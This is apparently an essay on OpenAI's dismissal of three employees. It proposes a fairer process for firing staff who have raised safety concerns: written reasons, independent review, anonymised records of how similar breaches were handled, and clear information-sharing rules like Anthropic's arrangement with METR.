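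OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, since they could embarrass the people involved or reveal the secrets the company is trying to protect. But it doesn't explain why the company would refuse to tell the three in writing why they were dismissed. Legal caution is a more likely explanation, because a written reason can become evidence if it turns out to be wrong or the company later gives a different one, which is also why it would be useful to the people dismissed.

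### What a fair process needs

Before making a final decision, the employer should give the employee written reasons that specify the rule, the information, the date and the evidence, and let her answer them. If OpenAI had told Balesni which document it objected to, he could have tried to produce the permission he says he had.

Someone independent should then review the case if the employee has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer needs clearance to see the company's secrets and must not report to the managers she criticised. An internal board committee might be enough for a junior employee, but an outside reviewer would be better when the dispute involves senior executives. In the meantime, the company can suspend her access to protect its secrets while continuing to pay her. At a salary of $400,000, a two-week review would cost about $15,000.

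Some employees might raise a concern just to delay a dismissal they expect. The review would delay it by only two weeks, as long as the reviewer lets the company dismiss people for conduct that would get anyone else dismissed.

The reviewer can judge that only by comparing how the company handled similar breaches. The company should keep a record of what it did each time someone used an unapproved app or sent a document to the wrong person. It could then give staff a short summary that names no one, saying for instance that it had dismissed one person for sending unreleased design details to an outsider and warned four others for using an unapproved app. Employees would learn which breaches lead to dismissal, and the independent reviewer could confirm that the summary was accurate.

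Clear rules can prevent some of these disputes. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories such as model designs. Employees can check the list before talking to METR, though the list could still cover something METR needs to recognise a danger.
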